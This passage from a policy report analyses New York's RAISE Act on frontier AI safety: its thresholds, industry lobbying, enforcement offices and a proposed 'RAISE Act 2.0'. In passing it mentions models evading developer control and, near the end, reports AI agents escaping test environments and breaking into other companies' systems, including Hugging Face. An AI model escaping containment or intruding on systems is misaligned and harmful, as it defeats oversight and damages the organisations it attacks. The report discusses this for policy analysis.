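The California text is broader than the June bill in one respect, the harms it covers. "Critical harm" in the June bill started at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 and the final law starts at more than 50. Catastrophic risk also includes a model evading its developer's or user's control, if this could lead to harm on that scale.

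### A costly model with little revenue

Suppose a laboratory in Manhattan has raised billions of dollars. It spends $250 million on the final training run of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, and releases the model in New York and California. Its revenue the previous year was $20 million, and it has no larger parent company.

Under the June bill, the laboratory is a large developer, so every duty in the bill applies to it, including the release ban. A first violation could cost it $10 million.

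Under SB 53, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report covering such things as the model's intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and comply with the employee protections. It is not required to have a safety framework or publish its risk assessments.

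Under the final law, a laboratory that is not a large frontier developer is in almost the same position as in California, except that it has 72 hours to report an incident and California's employee protections do not apply. It files no ownership statement and pays no fee. The penalties in the final law, like those in the main chapter of California's SB 53, apply only to large frontier developers, so the laboratory faces no fine under either if it fails to report an incident.

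Even if the model earned $2 billion in its first year on the market, the laboratory would not become a large frontier developer until the following January, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A laboratory owned by a company like Google would qualify from the start, since affiliates' revenue counts.

MultiState judged that both thresholds cover the most advanced developers. They do cover the established companies, but Safe Superintelligence, the research company Transformer named in October, resembles the laboratory in the example. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also describes the change as narrowing the group that has additional obligations.

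The revenue test covers some companies that the June bill would not have. For example, a company with $600 million in revenue that spent $60 million training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations is a large frontier developer under the final law. The June bill would not have covered it, because the model cost less than $100 million. Such cases should become more common if computing gets cheaper.

### Which objections the changes met

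The complaint about conflicting state rules influenced the final text most. Lobbyists argued that companies needed uniform state laws, according to Axios, and most of the final law matches California's. DFS can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy." The main remaining differences from California's law are the deadline and the DFS filings. NetChoice had wanted to leave the subject to Congress, and the changes did not do that.

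Hochul also met most of the objections about vagueness. Her amendments removed the duties to prevent "unreasonable risk" and to adopt "appropriate safeguards." They also removed the requirement to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, which the Business Software Alliance had called unworkable. In her approval message, Hochul made much the same complaint as the industry. The final law leaves some uncertainty of its own, since DFS could add reporting requirements later.

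In the June 9 print, the sponsors had already dealt with much of the objection about liability for users' actions. The final law goes further by tying its penalties to a developer's own failures, such as not making a required report or not following its framework. The law does not make developers liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enable, although Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that it would. A developer that published everything required, told the truth and followed its framework would owe no penalty under the law even if an attacker used its model.

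For open models, the removal of the release ban matters most. The law still doesn't exempt them, and publishing a model's weights still counts as deploying it, but a company no longer has to show that an open release would avoid unreasonable risk. The framework's section on cybersecurity covers only unreleased weights. The AI Alliance also complained that 10^26 operations is a poor measure of danger, but the final law keeps that number and relies on it even more heavily because the cost test has been removed.

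NetChoice and the Business Software Alliance objected to compulsory publication, without success. Large developers must now publish a framework on ten topics and a report with each new model, which is probably more than the June bill would have required. They can still redact trade secrets and security details. Companies selling in California had to publish the same kinds of documents anyway, so the additional burden in New York is small.

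The warnings about ordinary startups had little basis in the June bill, but the revenue test addressed Jack Clark's narrower concern about smaller companies that train large models.

The investors' main demand, the removal of annual audits, had been met before the legislature voted. CCIA's objection to the clause on contracts that shift liability to users had also succeeded by then. Neither change was part of the December bargain, although DWT's summary of the signed law still lists a yearly audit. Gounardes has since tried to restore outside checks. He introduced a separate bill on third-party verification in May 2026, according to the bill-tracking site Smith Moses (2026).

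### How the deal became law

Legislators introduced the replacement in the Assembly as A.9449 on January 6, 2026, and it went to the Senate Rules Committee as S.8828 two days later. The Senate passed it on January 28 by 58 votes to 1, the same margin as the June bill. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026), the official transcript, records no debate on it. Senator Walczyk cast the only vote against it. He was also alone in opposing five other bills that afternoon, so his vote may have had little to do with AI.

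The Assembly voted on March 11, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which reproduces the legislature's list of actions. The bill reached Hochul on March 20, and she signed it on March 27 as Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

The June bill was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it. The amendment moved that date to January 1, 2027, but it was not yet law on March 19. On a plain reading, the June bill was therefore in force for eight days, with its release ban and $10 million penalties, before the final law replaced it.

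## How did business groups respond to the signed law, and what has happened since?

On December 19, after the rewrite was agreed, Tech:NYC thanked Hochul for her leadership, having earlier warned against signing the June bill. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the law's similarity to California's because it gave companies "clearer expectations" across state lines while Congress had not acted. The group did not mention safety frameworks or incident reports in its statement. Its support depended on the two states having similar laws, so it could weaken if either state went further.

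OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the law covers, also supported it while calling for federal legislation, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). California already required most of the same paperwork from them, so they gave up little by supporting the law. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund the super PAC campaign against Bores.

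### The Business Council after the signing

The Business Council does not appear to have issued a statement on the signing. A week later, on December 26, Bloomberg Government's *NY Business Group Pushing AI Effort To Scrub Old Regulatory Laws* (2025) reported that the Council was backing a plan to use AI to clear away thousands of outdated laws that it considered unfriendly to business. Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, was preparing a bill to repeal them. Mulligan, the Council's president, described the effort as a first step to "get rid of the junk." The Council was working with Bores while part of the technology industry was trying to end his career.

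Hochul gave her State of the State address on January 13, 2026, a week after legislators introduced the RAISE Act's replacement text. In the Business Council of New York State's *Statement in Response to the 2026 State of the State Address* (2026), Mulligan praised proposals on child care, environmental reviews and insurance costs and urged caution about new mandates on utilities, but did not mention AI.

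The Council's staff covered AI in a longer digest of the governor's agenda, the Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026). Its technology section lists:

- a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, known as DIGIT;
- labels on AI-generated content;
- a ban on certain deepfakes before elections;
- limits on children's use of chatbots built into social media.

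The section gives no opinion on any of these proposals. It also does not mention the RAISE Act, which is unsurprising because the section lists new proposals and Hochul had already signed the act.

The same summary includes a plan to use new technology to search the state's regulations for outdated or burdensome rules, which is close to what the Council and Bores had proposed. The Council later commended Hochul and the legislature for "utilizing AI to remove duplicative and redundant regulation." The idea has therefore made some progress, though not necessarily through Bores's bill.

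### Its memos on other AI bills

In spring 2026 the Council opposed three AI bills, all of which would have reached far more businesses than the RAISE Act does.

The New York AI Act was a bill against discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring. The Business Council objected most strongly to letting individuals sue. The bill would have presumed a business liable unless it could show otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence," and the Council expected lawyers to target small firms that could not afford a trial. Its example was a Dairy Queen on Long Island whose owners faced a $6 million lawsuit over how often they paid their staff. They settled for $450,000, of which $305,000 went to lawyers and fees, while the former workers received less than $200 each. The case did not involve AI, but it shows why small employers fear private lawsuits.

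The Council's other main complaint was about audits. By its account of the bill, a company that started using a covered hiring tool in January 2027 would need an outside audit by about July 2027, and others by July 2028 and July 2030. The Council cited testimony from an accounting firm that a first audit would cost $20,000 to $50,000 and later ones would be at the lower end of that range. At those prices, the three audits would cost roughly $60,000 to $90,000.

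The Council also wrote that no accredited firms or established guidelines for such audits existed. Investors had made the same argument against the RAISE Act a year earlier. The argument is in tension with a price quoted by a compliance firm, although a firm can sell audits before anyone has agreed on standards for them.

The second bill, which Bores sponsored in the Assembly, barred chatbot features considered unsafe for minors. The Business Council argued that it covered almost any AI tool with a text or voice interface, including homework tutors and customer service bots. One clause barred chatbots from using words such as "I" and "me," so a shopping assistant could not have told a child "I found three options for you." Another restricted a chatbot's memory to 12 hours. The Council also objected that:

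- operators would have to check the ages of all users, adults included, and so collect sensitive data about them;
- companies that supply the underlying model could be liable for products they did not control;
- an operator would have no chance to fix an honest mistake before facing penalties of $25,000 per violation.

The Council concluded that amendments could not fix the bill. Hochul signed a later version on October 28, 2026. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, says the law covers companion chatbots, a narrower group than the one the Council had complained about, so the sponsors may have met part of its objection. The law still requires age checks. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that needs no government identification, and must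 delete the age data afterward. Levy and LaCasse give January 1, 2027 as the law's starting date, while Fingerlakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) gives June 2027.

The Council was more accommodating about the third bill, which would have made companies liable when their chatbots gave advice reserved for licensed professionals. In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, the Council supported the aim of stopping chatbots from posing as doctors or lawyers. But it pointed out that the bill also covered chatbots that never claimed to be either, and might stop a doctor from using AI to draft clinical notes. It asked the sponsors to limit the bill to impersonation, exempt tools that professionals use or supervise, and protect operators that clearly disclose that users are talking to a machine.

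Press reports in November listed the laws that the attorney general's new AI unit would enforce, and neither this bill nor the New York AI Act was among them. The two bills had probably not become law by then, though the lists may be incomplete.

The Council did not cite the RAISE Act in any of the three memos. To argue that New York already had enough law, it pointed to anti-discrimination statutes and the state's 2025 law on AI companions. It also told legislators that enforcement by the attorney general alone was "most appropriate" for the children's chatbot bill. The RAISE Act had always left enforcement to the attorney general alone, and its audit requirement was removed before it passed. Two of the Council's main complaints about AI bills therefore did not apply to the version that reached Hochul, which may be another reason the Council stayed out of that fight.

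In the same month that Hochul signed the chatbot bill, the Council announced Will Williams's appointment to lead its AI lobbying, which is only part of his job.

### The RAISE Act as a reason not to regulate

The US Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation separate from the Business Council, cited the RAISE Act in October 2026 testimony on ten AI bills before the New York City Council. Tomkowitz (2026), a senior director at the Chamber, wrote that since the state had recently enacted the RAISE Act, the City Council "should assess whether the bills before it are necessary." He also warned that a separate city regime could put conflicting obligations on businesses and discourage investment. Business groups had criticized the RAISE Act as part of a patchwork of state laws, but once it was enacted, the Chamber could use it to argue against additional city rules.

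The argument applies to only a small part of the city's package. If the City Council had compared its bills with the state law, as Tomkowitz suggested, it would have found little duplication. One of the bills dealt with reporting AI incidents, which the RAISE Act covers for frontier developers. Others dealt with chatbots, deepfakes and rewards for whistleblowers, which the RAISE Act does not address. Another would have required outside validation before anyone could sell or deploy an AI system, a stricter requirement than the yearly audit that the state legislature had dropped from the RAISE Act.

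Tomkowitz's objection to the bills' scope was better. He argued that terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" were broad enough to cover routine business software, and that the city should focus on clearly defined high-risk uses. The RAISE Act avoids this problem by applying only to developers of models above a very high computing threshold. He also supported protecting employees and contractors who report genuine public safety concerns in good faith, which the RAISE Act does not do.

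### Preparing for January 1

The state has put DIGIT, the DFS office that Hochul proposed in January, in charge of administering the RAISE Act. On September 21, 2026, she announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026). As deputy director, Gilman will oversee the law's rollout. DIGIT must also report every year on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law.

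DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027, to register.

A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) to enforce the law in court. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit.

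DIGIT can itself fine large developers over ownership statements and fees, but James's office has to sue to penalize a developer for concealing a critical safety incident or misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

Both offices are starting small. DIGIT had one full-time employee about three months before the law was due to take effect, and ASSET was still hiring in mid-November. ASSET also has to deal with online scams, data security, harmful intimate images and the new rules on children's chatbots. The public regularly complains about those issues, but people outside a frontier developer may not know when it fails to report an incident.

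Tips from employees could help, and in September James's office publicized an online portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. But anyone who uses it has to rely on other laws for protection against retaliation.

The state also plans to test models itself. On the day the registration portal opened, Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will test frontier systems, study how they work and train safety experts. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the center stems from a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others. The center could provide some of the outside checking that the legislature removed from the RAISE Act. But the Act does not require any company to hand over a model, so the center would presumably need the developer's cooperation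 to test anything unreleased.

### Pressure for a stronger law, and against it

At the September announcement, Hochul said the state could look into further safeguards, such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. A bill in Congress would similarly require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down a covered system. Hochul spoke after several cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. Earlier that month, executives of several large AI companies had called for an industrywide slowdown.

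In response, a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation," the argument trade groups had used against the June bill. Congress is also considering whether to override state AI laws, as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would do. In June, a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject the draft. If such a measure passed soon, it could displace the RAISE Act before New York enforced it against anyone.

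Gounardes, by contrast, wants to expand oversight. At the end of October, he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, which would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would bring back a spending test in place of the revenue test, partly to cover well-funded companies with no public products.

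The bill would also restore, in stronger form, two powers the state lost during 2025. Independent examiners licensed by the state would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. Other parts go well beyond the June bill. Companies would have to report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated, and DIGIT could limit the computing power they use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

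Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argued for the examiners, citing a July incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated had limited access to company information and only a few days to work.

Business groups could oppose the examiners with arguments they have already made. Tomkowitz opposed the city's plan for outside validation partly because it did not distinguish between risky and harmless systems. That objection would be weak against a bill limited to companies spending over $1 billion. The Business Council's complaint about a shortage of qualified auditors would be harder to dismiss, because Snyder himself wants examiners with the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, and the state would have to compete with those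 companies to hire them.

The legislature's two-year term ends with 2026, so the sponsors would need to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, the month the original law takes effect.
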